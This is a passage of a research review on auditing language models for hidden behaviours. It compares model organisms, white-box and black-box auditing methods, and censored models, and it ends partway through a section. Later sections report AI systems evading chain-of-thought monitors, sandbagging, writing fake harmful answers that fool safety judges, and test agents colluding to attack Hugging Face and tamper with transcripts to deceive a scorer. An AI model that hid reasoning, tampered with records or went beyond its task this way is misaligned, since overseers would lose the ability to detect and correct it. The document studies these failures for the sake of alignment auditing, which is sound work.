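*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes keeping only the first part of each matrix in the AuditBench models and asking the resulting model 15 questions that invite a confession. An investigator with ten guesses then identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of trials on document-trained models, depending on the form of training against confession, but in only 18% to 38% of trials on transcript-trained models.

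The strongest direction may hold the planted behaviour while weaker ones hold the effects of training against confession, which would explain why removing the weaker ones brings the confessions back. The researchers call this speculative and know of no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* also reports that the strongest directions correspond to fine-tuned behaviours.

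AuditBench probably suits this method because each model has exactly one planted behaviour. The researchers tried it on a version of the auditing-game model, which exploits many errors in its graders. Keeping one direction revealed nothing, while keeping three revealed three of the 52 errors and led the investigator to mention reward models. The method also requires the original model, and the researchers have tried it only on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which confines the weight changes to a few directions from the start.

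*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the same truncation with a technique that never looks at the weights and did about as well. The technique finds words that the fine-tuned model rates as more likely than a reference model does, then makes the fine-tuned model more likely to write them. It needs only token probabilities, and it still worked when the researchers had no original model and used a reference with a safety prompt instead. The gap between models trained on documents and models trained on transcripts matches what Sheshadri and colleagues found with other tools.

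### One behaviour trained in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* directly tests whether white-box results depend on how a model organism is made. The researchers trained 61 models from two small ones, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model learned one of three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, or mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

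They used seven training methods. Six fine-tuned a finished chat model using transcript distillation, synthetic documents or **direct preference optimisation** (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

The seventh method, integrated training, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, including about 378,000 preference pairs from a late stage of training. The researchers put the behaviour into less than 2.5% of this data and repeated that stage, so the model learned its odd behaviour along with everything else it learned in that stage. For Gemma, they added a similar stage of their own.

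Any method finds a behaviour more easily when it appears more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models within each family showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the models had rates within six percentage points of the integrated model's. The behaviour appeared in only about 30% of answers about cakes and 12% of answers about food, compared with about 75% of answers about military subjects.

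On unrelated prompts, the models leaked the behaviour in an average of 0.14% of answers, and no model in the main results exceeded 1%. Some of these apparent leaks were probably judging errors, since the judge also flagged 0.02% of answers from unmodified models. At a leak rate of 0.14%, an auditor would need about 2,100 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

As a further check, the researchers gave a language model each model's answers to 20 unrelated prompts and had it guess what was unusual, without telling it the behaviour. Its guesses scored close to the minimum for most models. They scored higher for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left document-trained submarine models out of their main results.

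They then applied four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. They also tried sparse autoencoders on 12 Gemma models, but only one scored above the noise level, by a small margin.

The activation oracle gives the clearest results. It received the differences between the trained and original models' activations on unrelated prompts, and an investigator guessed the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions. For models trained directly, the guesses were right 41.1% of the time on average. This supports reading internals, because the activations contained information about the behaviour on prompts where the text almost never did.

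Scores were much lower on the integrated models, averaging 10.8%. In every family, these models had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score with both the oracle and steering. In one counterexample, the logit lens revealed the Italian-food behaviour fairly well in the integrated OLMo model.

Apart from this, no training method consistently made models easier or harder to read, and the ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The source of the data also mattered. Submarine models trained on wholly invented examples were less readable than those trained on adapted existing data. Chance had little effect, at least for the cake models, which scored similarly when trained on the data in three different orders. A benchmark that uses one or two training methods could therefore rank white-box tools differently from one that uses others, even with the same behaviours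 at the same strength.

### Behaviours learned from another model's answers

The researchers made 96 more models by distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Each student started as a clean model from the other family, so Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers and vice versa. This kept students from picking up a teacher's traits through unrelated data, which can happen when both start as the same model. The researchers again matched how often student and teacher showed the behaviour.

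| How the model acquired its behaviour | Average activation-oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0% |
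| Distillation from integrated teachers | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of ordinary fine-tuning data leaves a recognisable mark. A student never sees that data, only its teacher's normal answers, some of which contain the behaviour. Distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour from the tools, since students whose teachers were only instructed to show it were among the easiest to read. But those teachers also leaked the behaviour far more often, in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers, so their students are hard to compare with the rest.

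These results weaken the argument that better test models would favour white-box methods. The integrated and distilled models are more realistic, but by design they show their behaviour about as often as the others in the same family. An auditor who asks about military history should therefore notice the submarines about as easily in all of them, while an auditor who relies on an activation oracle does much worse on some of the more realistic ones.

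However, the study doesn't show that black-box methods would do better. Its black-box check used only answers to unrelated prompts, and nobody ran scaffolded prefills or text completion on these models. Even an auditor who asks the right questions might miss the Italian-food behaviour. The unmodified Gemma model showed it in 2.8% of answers about food, so 100 food questions would produce about 3 such answers from that model and about 12 from the modified one, none of which would look odd on its own.

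The strongest white-box scores in the table generally came from comparing a model with a reference version that lacked the behaviour. An auditor may not have such a reference, and the researchers point out that many commercial models have no natural one. They also acknowledge that their models are small, that the behaviours are harmless, and that their integrated method is limited to one stage of training. They expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

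### Whether a test model still works normally

Wang and colleagues, in *How to train your model organism*, start from a different problem: fine-tuning can damage a model. Two cake-baking models from the *Lottery* show the planted behaviour equally often, but one answers ordinary questions normally and the other repeats itself.

They therefore validate each model organism by comparing it with its original. They measure knowledge with a multiple-choice test and chat quality with scores from a language-model judge. To check whether the model's written reasoning still looks natural, they test how well a judge can tell its solutions to maths problems from the original's. For activations, they apply Minder and colleagues' method and count how many of the resulting words reveal the planted behaviour. On each scale, a score of 1 means the model is indistinguishable from its original.

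The researchers first applied the criteria to 80 of the *Pando* models. The released versions scored 0.86 for chat quality and 0.47 for natural reasoning. They then trained new versions with DPO on the same rules, which significantly improved both scores. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. Damage to the test models may therefore partly explain its poor results on *Pando*.

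A similar relationship held in 19 OLMo models from the *Lottery*. The logit lens worked better on models closer to their originals, meaning those that scored higher for knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58).

Differences between the three behaviours may explain part of this. The cake models were generally the hardest to read, and one of the fine-tuned OLMo cake models needed about 13,500 training examples, while the other two behaviours needed at most about 4,000. If longer training did more damage, the cake models would score low on both measures even if the damage did not affect readability.

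### When a model explains its own bias

Wang and colleagues also made models with a more realistic fault, a bias in medical reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training data contained only the chosen answers, with no reasoning that the model could repeat during an audit.

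The researchers audited the 163 versions that showed their bias reliably enough. An investigator agent received ten examples of biased answers and could question the model. In some setups, it could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

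They then measured how often each model's written reasoning explicitly used the patient's sex, age or race to reach a biased answer. This **verbalisation rate** correlated at 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. Some of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases rather than between models with the same bias. Still, it fits the leak argument, which is that black-box methods succeed to the extent that a model writes down what it should have kept hidden. Nobody had trained these models to hide their reasons, and a capable concealer would presumably give other reasons.

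Here, the finding that models closer to their originals are easier to read held for only some behaviours and tools. With the racial bias, models that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more, both in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.34) and through the Jacobian lens (0.49). But with the gender bias, models that had kept more of their chat quality revealed less through the Jacobian lens (−0.40).

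### Disagreement about mixing in other data

The three studies reach different conclusions about adding unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible without losing the planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, adding an equal amount lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so.

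Differences in method may explain much of this. When Minder and colleagues added data, some of their models also learned the false facts less well, so some of the drop in readability may have come from weaker behaviour. The *Lottery* held the strength of the behaviour constant. It also mixed chat data into the training data for most of its models, whereas Minder and colleagues added web text to invented documents. About 36% of the *Lottery*'s chat dataset were duplicates, which may have made the mixture less varied than the researchers intended.

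Wang and colleagues' medical models had almost no readable trace before chat data was mixed in, so the added data had little to fix, and it did some harm. The models picked up its style, and bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of their solutions to maths problems, compared with 1.5% for the original model. In all six comparisons, their reasoning became easier to tell apart from the original model's.

Instead, they recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original:

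*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*(original) + *q* · *W*(trained).

The parameter *q* sets how much of its new training the model keeps, from none at 0 (the original model) to all at 1. For one model with the age bias, lowering *q* to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, while its other abilities moved back towards the original's. Lowering *q* repairs damage to those abilities, but the behaviour still comes from a narrow set of examples.

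### Two meanings of realism

The *Lottery* found that more realistic models were often harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that they were often easier. Both results can be true because realism means something different in each study. In the *Lottery*, a model is realistic if it acquired its behaviour the way a commercial model might, whereas for Wang and colleagues it is realistic if it still works like the original after training.

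A model can be realistic by most of Wang and colleagues' criteria even if its behaviour has an unusual origin. For example, someone could fine-tune a model on a few hundred examples about submarines, move its weights part of the way back to their original values, and get a model that chats as well as the original.

The studies also emphasise different tools. The drop for integrated models was most consistent for activation oracles and steering, while Wang and colleagues' correlations on the same family of models are for the logit lens. The logit lens works only if a middle layer represents words in roughly the way the last layer does. Damage from training could plausibly disrupt this, making the logit lens fail on a model that still shows its behaviour.

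If so, crude fine-tuning raises white-box scores by leaving a trace of the training subject throughout the model, and lowers them by damaging the model. The net effect would vary with the training method and the tool, which might be one reason the *Lottery* found no stable ranking. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the origin of a behaviour and the damage to the model independently, which none of these studies did.

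### Blaming the test model

The third view has a weakness too. If researchers can blame the test model whenever a method fails, no result will count against the method. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that look for differences between two models. On a model trained to keep a secret, the agents found differences from the original model but not the intended behaviour, and the researchers argue that the model organism was at fault. They may be right, since fine-tuning often changes more than its designers intend. Checks like those of Wang and colleagues help most when researchers apply them before the audit and keep the result whichever method does better.

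A model could pass such checks without being a capable concealer. The *Lottery*'s models and the medical models have unusual habits, but nobody trained them to hide those habits from an auditor. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that models prompted to deceive strategically could mislead both black-box and white-box audits.

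Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying behaviours that nobody planted. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters to bring out a particular behaviour, and the behaviour strengthens more in models that already had it. The researchers applied the method to model organisms, but also to Gemma 3 27B, which can appear distressed after several turns of conversation, and to a Qwen model that claims to have run code when it can't run any. No artificial training recipe made these two behaviours easier or harder to find. However, researchers can test a method on them only because they had already noticed them, so these behaviours are poor stand-ins for something a model conceals well.

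## Whether a model that hides on its own would leak as a trained one does

Most of the secret-keeping models in these experiments keep secrets because researchers trained them on examples of doing so. Auditors worry more about a model that hides something because it has worked out that hiding serves its aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) describes one such model, the **schemer**, which understands how its developers train and test it and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance that standard methods would produce a schemer at about 25%, assuming that they produce a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. He expects schemers to be hard to detect, especially from behaviour alone, because they would pretend to be aligned on any test of their motives.

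### Why an aim might hide better than a trained denial

A model trained not to confess can learn to deny its secret without having any reason to hide it, so the training covers only the kinds of question its designers thought of. A schemer has a reason to hide its aim whatever the prompt, because revealing it to people who could retrain the model would work against that aim.

Suppose an auditor makes the model begin its answer with "My secret is:". A model trained to deny its secret may go on to state it. A schemer could instead make up a harmless secret, and the auditor might take it for a confession.

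The argument assumes that the aim stays active whenever the model produces text, but it may not. A language model can write as a user, a journalist or a character in a story, and an aim it acquired in training might be active only when it writes as the assistant. Such a model could hide its aim perfectly in conversation and still reveal it in raw text. However, when Anthropic's researchers trained an "honest-only" persona into models that lied, some of the lying carried over to that persona, so roles aren't fully separate. To hide, the model also has to recognise an unfamiliar prompt as a threat before it has written too much, which takes some ability.

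### Why a deceiver might give itself away

In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that real deceivers could be easier to catch than its test models. The test models underperformed whenever a password was missing, so they didn't have to reason about when or how to sandbag. A model that sandbags for its own reasons probably would.

Carlsmith argues that a schemer might perform worse in training than a model that simply does the task, because it also has to reason from its long-term goal to the value of performing well now, and keep checking for opportunities to escape. He suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real opportunities to escape hard to tell from traps.

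How much this helps an auditor depends on where the reasoning happens. Many current models reason in writing, in a **chain of thought**, before they answer. If a deceiver has to plan there, a monitor that reads the text can catch it. If it can plan in its activations while writing an ordinary answer, only a white-box method has a chance of detecting the plan. There may also be little planning to detect, because a schemer could adopt a policy of behaving well whenever it is in doubt, which takes hardly any thought on each prompt.

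### Censored models

Behaviour that nobody planted as a test offers some evidence on both arguments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they know the facts.

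The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 such subjects, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the final test. They scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model of similar ability. The main tests covered Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

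| Technique | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues a document in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it | Among the best |
| Worked examples | 16 of the model's own accurate answers to general questions come before the sensitive one | Among the best |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects | Among the best, especially on the smaller model |
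| Assistant prefill | The answer begins by rephrasing the question | More true facts and fewer refusals |
| User persona sampling | The model continues a user's message, for instance one that objects to its first answer | Less honest than ordinary questioning |
| Sparse autoencoder | Researchers look for features that reveal more than the words on the page | No evidence that it helped |

Across ten answers per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts by default and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. No technique removed every false answer.

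User persona sampling was the best technique on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' planted secrets, but here it did worse than simply asking. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote a reply, which was still censored. A technique that works on planted secrets can therefore fail on a secret with another origin, even when other black-box techniques succeed.

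The text-completion prompt also helped the model considerably, because it described the censorship and asked for an answer without it. An auditor would have to suspect censorship before writing such a prompt, but could use worked examples without that suspicion. Even examples of unrelated chat made the models noticeably more honest, as did fine-tuning on one ordinary chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the best techniques seem to work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information, and suggest that models may forget their censorship training in longer conversations. A trained habit could plausibly fail this way, but a schemer would have as much reason to hide after sixteen exchanges as after one.

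The two best prompting techniques also considerably raised the honesty scores of much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B had all scored below 30% by default.

To detect falsehoods, the researchers showed each censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes took less compute, but did worse than this method on Qwen3-32B and about equally well on the smaller model. Asking for a confession was less dependable, because the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

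The results are evidence against the idea that only artificial test models leak, since these are commercial models whose developers had no wish to help auditors. The study shows that concealment trained in at commercial scale leaks in much the same way as concealment trained in a laboratory. But the developers did train the censorship in, and nothing suggests that the models censor themselves to protect an aim of their own. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models that have their own reasons to conceal.

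### Fake answers to dangerous requests

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of deception that developers don't appear to have intended. Some models answer dangerous requests with text that looks harmful but contains deliberate errors that make it useless. In one example, QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

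The researchers gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and pretending to comply. Many preferred to pretend. The preference varied unpredictably even within a family: Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not. Reasoning before answering made no significant difference, and models that lied more on a separate honesty benchmark were no more likely to pretend. Because the researchers suggested pretending, the experiment measures what models choose when offered that option. However, other researchers had seen Claude 3 Opus sometimes pretend to accept a request and then give unhelpful information.

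Next, the researchers told the models to write convincing fakes and gave the results to eight automated judges that developers use to measure how often a model gives harmful help. The fakes fooled all eight, including two designed to distinguish compliance from accuracy. More capable models wrote better fakes.

Linear probes did much better. The researchers trained them on true statements that a model had been told to present either honestly or dishonestly. On three models, the probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of the ordinary ones. But that test was easy, because the fake answers also differed from the ordinary ones in subject and instructions. A better test used school maths problems rewritten to sound harmful, with instructions to deceive. If a model gets such a problem wrong but solves the harmless version, the error is probably deliberate.

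On these problems, the researchers also compared the probes with text monitors that could read the chain of thought. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of deceptions a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Audited model | Linear probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning and answer | GPT-4.1 Nano reading the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
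| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 | 84.2 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 | 78.2 |
| Average of all eight models | 49.2 | 47.0 | 43.5 |

The probes and the GPT-5 monitor did about equally well, and their averages differ by well under the margins of error. Panfilov and colleagues think the monitor did well because the models wrote down their intention to deceive. The judges that failed had read only the answers. So the study shows a large advantage for white-box methods over reading the answers alone, but no clear advantage over reading both the answers and the reasoning.

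This fits AISI's argument that deceivers will reveal themselves when they reason. But the models in this comparison were told to deceive, and their written reasoning may only have repeated those instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned QwQ-32B to get harmful-sounding maths problems wrong without being told to, and the probes still separated its deceptive answers from its honest ones.

The most worrying result for white-box methods is that the probes gave no meaningful signal on models with an unfaithful chain of thought, meaning written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. This may be because the probes averaged their scores over the reasoning as well as the answer, and so responded partly to activations that arise while a model writes about deceiving someone. If so, they could fail in the same cases as a monitor that reads the text, which is where an auditor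 would need them most.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

If reasoning gives deceptive models away, that helps a text-only auditor only while models write their reasoning down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes standard tests in which a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and answers a question about what the model did. Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. With longer reasoning, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, the testers added information that changed Astra's answers, and its chain of thought justified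 those answers as if it had reached them independently.

Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than Sol. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly.

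When told to underperform without being noticed, Astra could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging. In another test, it was told to secretly sabotage OpenAI's software while doing ordinary programming. It was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but a sensitive monitor that also read its actions caught nearly every attempt.

Astra was instructed to evade in nearly all of these cases, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI did find that Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do. In one test, telling Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. This is some evidence for the first argument, since Astra adapted to a monitor without being shown how to hide from it. OpenAI is fairly confident that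 it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and it hasn't yet established why the control increased.

Other results support AISI's argument. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so if a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, that reasoning can still be read. A schemer would need to work out whether it was being watched, and Astra often did this openly. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest.

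The protection therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, which is growing. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks a model can complete without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer. If a model can decide silently whether to hide, a text monitor can check only its answers and actions.

A model's actions can still be revealing. In one test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra scored better on action monitoring partly because it was worse at hiding its actions. A model can evidently get better at controlling its reasoning without improving as much at other ways of hiding.

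The case for white-box methods would be much stronger if someone had used a frontier model's activations to catch it hiding something that its text didn't show. OpenAI lists activation monitoring only as one of the alternatives it is investigating. Anthropic came closer when its natural language autoencoders picked up signs of unspoken suspicion about tests, but a model can suspect a test without hiding an aim.

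### What agents wrote during the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought.

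The test asked each agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

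Nobody had trained these agents as a test of concealment. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, or around half under looser criteria. The agents developed a technique that made a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found it in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials.

The agents wrote about all this openly. One wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence?" in a transcript that a scorer with full access could have read. The investigators learned from such passages that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, and that they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. The agents' actions alone would have shown the attack but left its purpose much less clear.

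METR isn't sure why the agents tampered with their actions but not their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look there. If so, the agents were inventive in hiding their actions but left their reasoning exposed because they had no experience of being judged on it.

The incident is good evidence that models can start concealing things on their own and still reveal it in text. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because wherever the agents explained their tampering, they wanted to fool an automated scorer, whereas a schemer would hide from the people who read the transcripts. The most successful tampering might also leave no trace. METR considers this unlikely, because it would expect to have seen attempts that fell between the small trials and a perfect deception.

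Most transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, even though the evidence was in the transcript.

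### The cases that nobody catches

These natural cases include only models that hid something someone noticed, which creates a selection problem. If concealment that leaks is easier to notice, leaky models will make up a larger share of the known cases than of all models that hide something.

Let *q* be the share of concealing models that leak in text. Suppose auditors catch a share *a* of the models that leak and a share *b* of those that don't. The share of known cases that leak is then

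*qa* / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*].

Suppose we learn of 80% of the concealing models that leak and 2% of those that don't. If half of all concealing models leak, leaky models will make up about 98% of the known cases. If only a tenth leak, they will still make up about 82%. An auditor who saw leaks in four out of five known cases therefore could not conclude that most concealing models leak.

The censored models show how selection can work. Casademunt and colleagues know that these models are hiding facts because the models sometimes state them. A model that gave the same false answer every time would have looked ignorant. The researchers also favored questions that the models answered truthfully on some attempts and falsely on others over questions that the models always refused.

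Most of the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators for the Hugging Face attack came from a search for the message board's address. OpenAI had first noticed the agents' activity a few days earlier, when heavy agent traffic caused an outage in its package repository. It would have been less likely to notice agents that cheated alone and quietly.

Planted secrets avoid this problem because researchers know every secret, including those auditors miss. That is a reason to keep using model organisms even if natural cases are more realistic.

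Selection also affects the evidence that white-box tools work. Panfilov and colleagues write that they can use probes to detect strategic dishonesty only once someone has identified the behaviour. Researchers need known examples to choose a probe's settings and verify what it flags, and so far they have usually found those examples by reading what models wrote. A probe that works on these examples may have learned to recognise deception that also shows in text, so its success doesn't establish that it would recognise deception that never does.

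## Experiments that could decide between the two cases

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the right answer to every audit and can control how much the model leaks. They can therefore test the competing explanations by lowering the leak rate and measuring how well each kind of method performs, since the explanations predict different results.

| View | Black-box methods | White-box methods | What would count against the view |
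|---|---|---|---|
| Leak view: black-box methods win because test models leak | Success falls with the leak rate | Success holds | White-box success falls just as far |
| Marginal-value view: internals add nothing an auditor needs | Keep their lead, or fall together with white-box methods | Add nothing to a good text-only audit | A white-box tool clearly improves that audit on models that rarely leak |
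| Recipe view: the way researchers train test models decides the winner | Rank changes with the training recipe | Rank changes with the training recipe | The same ranking under every recipe |

The leak view's prediction about black-box methods is nearly true by definition, because a model that seldom reveals its secret in text is harder to catch by reading text. But its prediction about white-box methods could easily turn out wrong.

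Someone might also apply the marginal-value view only to models in use today. Better white-box results on models that rarely leak wouldn't refute that narrower view. They would show roughly how low the leak rate must fall before auditors should change their methods. Developers would still have to measure how much their own models leak.

### Crossing leak rates with methods

In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of the factors they vary. They would train each hidden behaviour with several recipes, make a leaky and a tight version with each recipe, and audit every model with both kinds of method. The leaky versions might reveal the secret in about 1% of samples and the tight ones in fewer than 0.1%. All versions would have to show the behaviour equally often and pass checks that they otherwise work normally.

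Researchers could make a tight version by training the model further on examples in which it keeps its secret after a prefill, when writing the user's turn, and when continuing raw text. That extra training might itself change the activations, so the leaky version needs the same amount of extra training on something unrelated. Otherwise, a drop in white-box success could come from the training rather than from better concealment.

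Let *B* and *W* be the success rates of the black-box and white-box methods. The result that matters is how far the gap between them moves:

*D* = (*W*(tight) − *B*(tight)) − (*W*(leaky) − *B*(leaky)).

Suppose black-box methods find 60% of behaviours in leaky models and white-box methods find 40%. If black-box methods find 30% in tight models and white-box methods still find 40%, *D* is 30 percentage points, as the leak view predicts. If the rates in tight models are instead 30% and 10%, both have fallen by 30 points and *D* is zero.

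Testing the marginal-value view also requires audits that combine methods. One group of auditors would use the best text-only tools, a second would use those plus a white-box tool, and a third would use the text-only tools with more text samples, matching the second group's extra budget. Wang and colleagues built a similar trade-off into their audits of biased medical models, where the auditor had 15 turns and requesting a white-box tool's output used two of them. They argue that white-box methods should always be tested in combination with text, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly prompt the model too.

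The closest existing experiment is *Pando*, whose models explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. *Pando* kept only models that followed their hidden rule in more than 95% of validation cases, so the behaviour was about equally strong in all of them. Every language-model auditor got the same ten cases and instructions, and only the extra information differed. But all 720 models came from one basic recipe, and the auditor couldn't choose its own questions. *Pando* also varied whether an explanation was true, rather than how rarely a model accidentally reveals its secret.

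### Attacks that training did not cover

Testing for a capable concealer takes more than holding back individual prompts from training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested AuditBench models on prompts and prefills that differed from those used in the training against confession. That training had not included the user's turn or raw text, the formats that the two best tools in their comparison used.

Researchers could instead hold out a different format for each group of models. With four formats (direct questions, prefills, the user's turn and raw text), they would train each group to keep its secret in three and audit it in the fourth. If black-box methods succeed mainly in the held-out format, the secrecy doesn't generalize beyond the training formats. If a model also keeps its secret in the held-out format, its white-box result is much more informative than one from a model trained on the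 format used to audit it.

### Equal effort on both sides

A method can score higher because someone spent longer tuning it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and their overall averages include those 12. One of them was the document-trained model that opposed AI regulation. Both white-box and black-box tools did well on that model, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour either kind, but all of these scores may overstate how well the tools work.

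*Pando*'s automated search for a better auditor suggests how gains can shrink on new models. The search used only models that decided whether to buy a car and had learned no explanations. Its best auditor beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models, by 1.4 on other kinds of decision and by 0.8 on models with false explanations. These differences are mostly within the margins of error, but tuned methods often gain less on models they weren't tuned on.

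Casademunt and colleagues used separate questions for tuning and testing. A fair comparison would also tune on some models and test on others, and would give each side the same number of settings to try and the same help from automatic prompt writing. People who believe in a method should probably do its tuning, since they have the most reason to do it well.

### Innocent models and blinded auditors

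The test needs decoys, which are models with no secret, because otherwise an auditor could catch every concealer by accusing every model. Unmodified models make weak decoys. Taylor and colleagues note that in the practice round of their sandbagging game, such models were easier to clear because they lacked odd behaviors.

Good decoys would go through the same training procedure as the concealers but learn a harmless habit. Some should also learn to deny having a secret when they have none. Otherwise a white-box tool could score well by detecting heavy fine-tuning, or training in denial, without finding anything hidden.

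Suppose 10% of the models an auditor examines are hiding something. One method flags 60% of these models, but also 30% of the models that hide nothing, so only about 18% of its flags are correct. A stricter method flags 45% and 5% respectively, so half of its flags are correct. A comparison without decoys would rank the first method higher. To show with 95% confidence that a method flags fewer than 5% of models that hide nothing, researchers would need to test it on at least 59 decoys and have it flag none of them.

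The auditors shouldn't know which models are decoys, what kinds of behaviour the researchers planted, or how leaky each model is. The judge who marks their guesses has to know the answer but shouldn't know which tool produced each guess. *The Model Organism Lottery* used such blinding for only some of its tools. For activation oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the behaviour had to guess it. For the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a judge who knew the behaviour scored the words directly. Recognising a known behaviour is easier than guessing an unknown one, so scores from the two procedures shouldn't be ranked together.

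### More than one recipe

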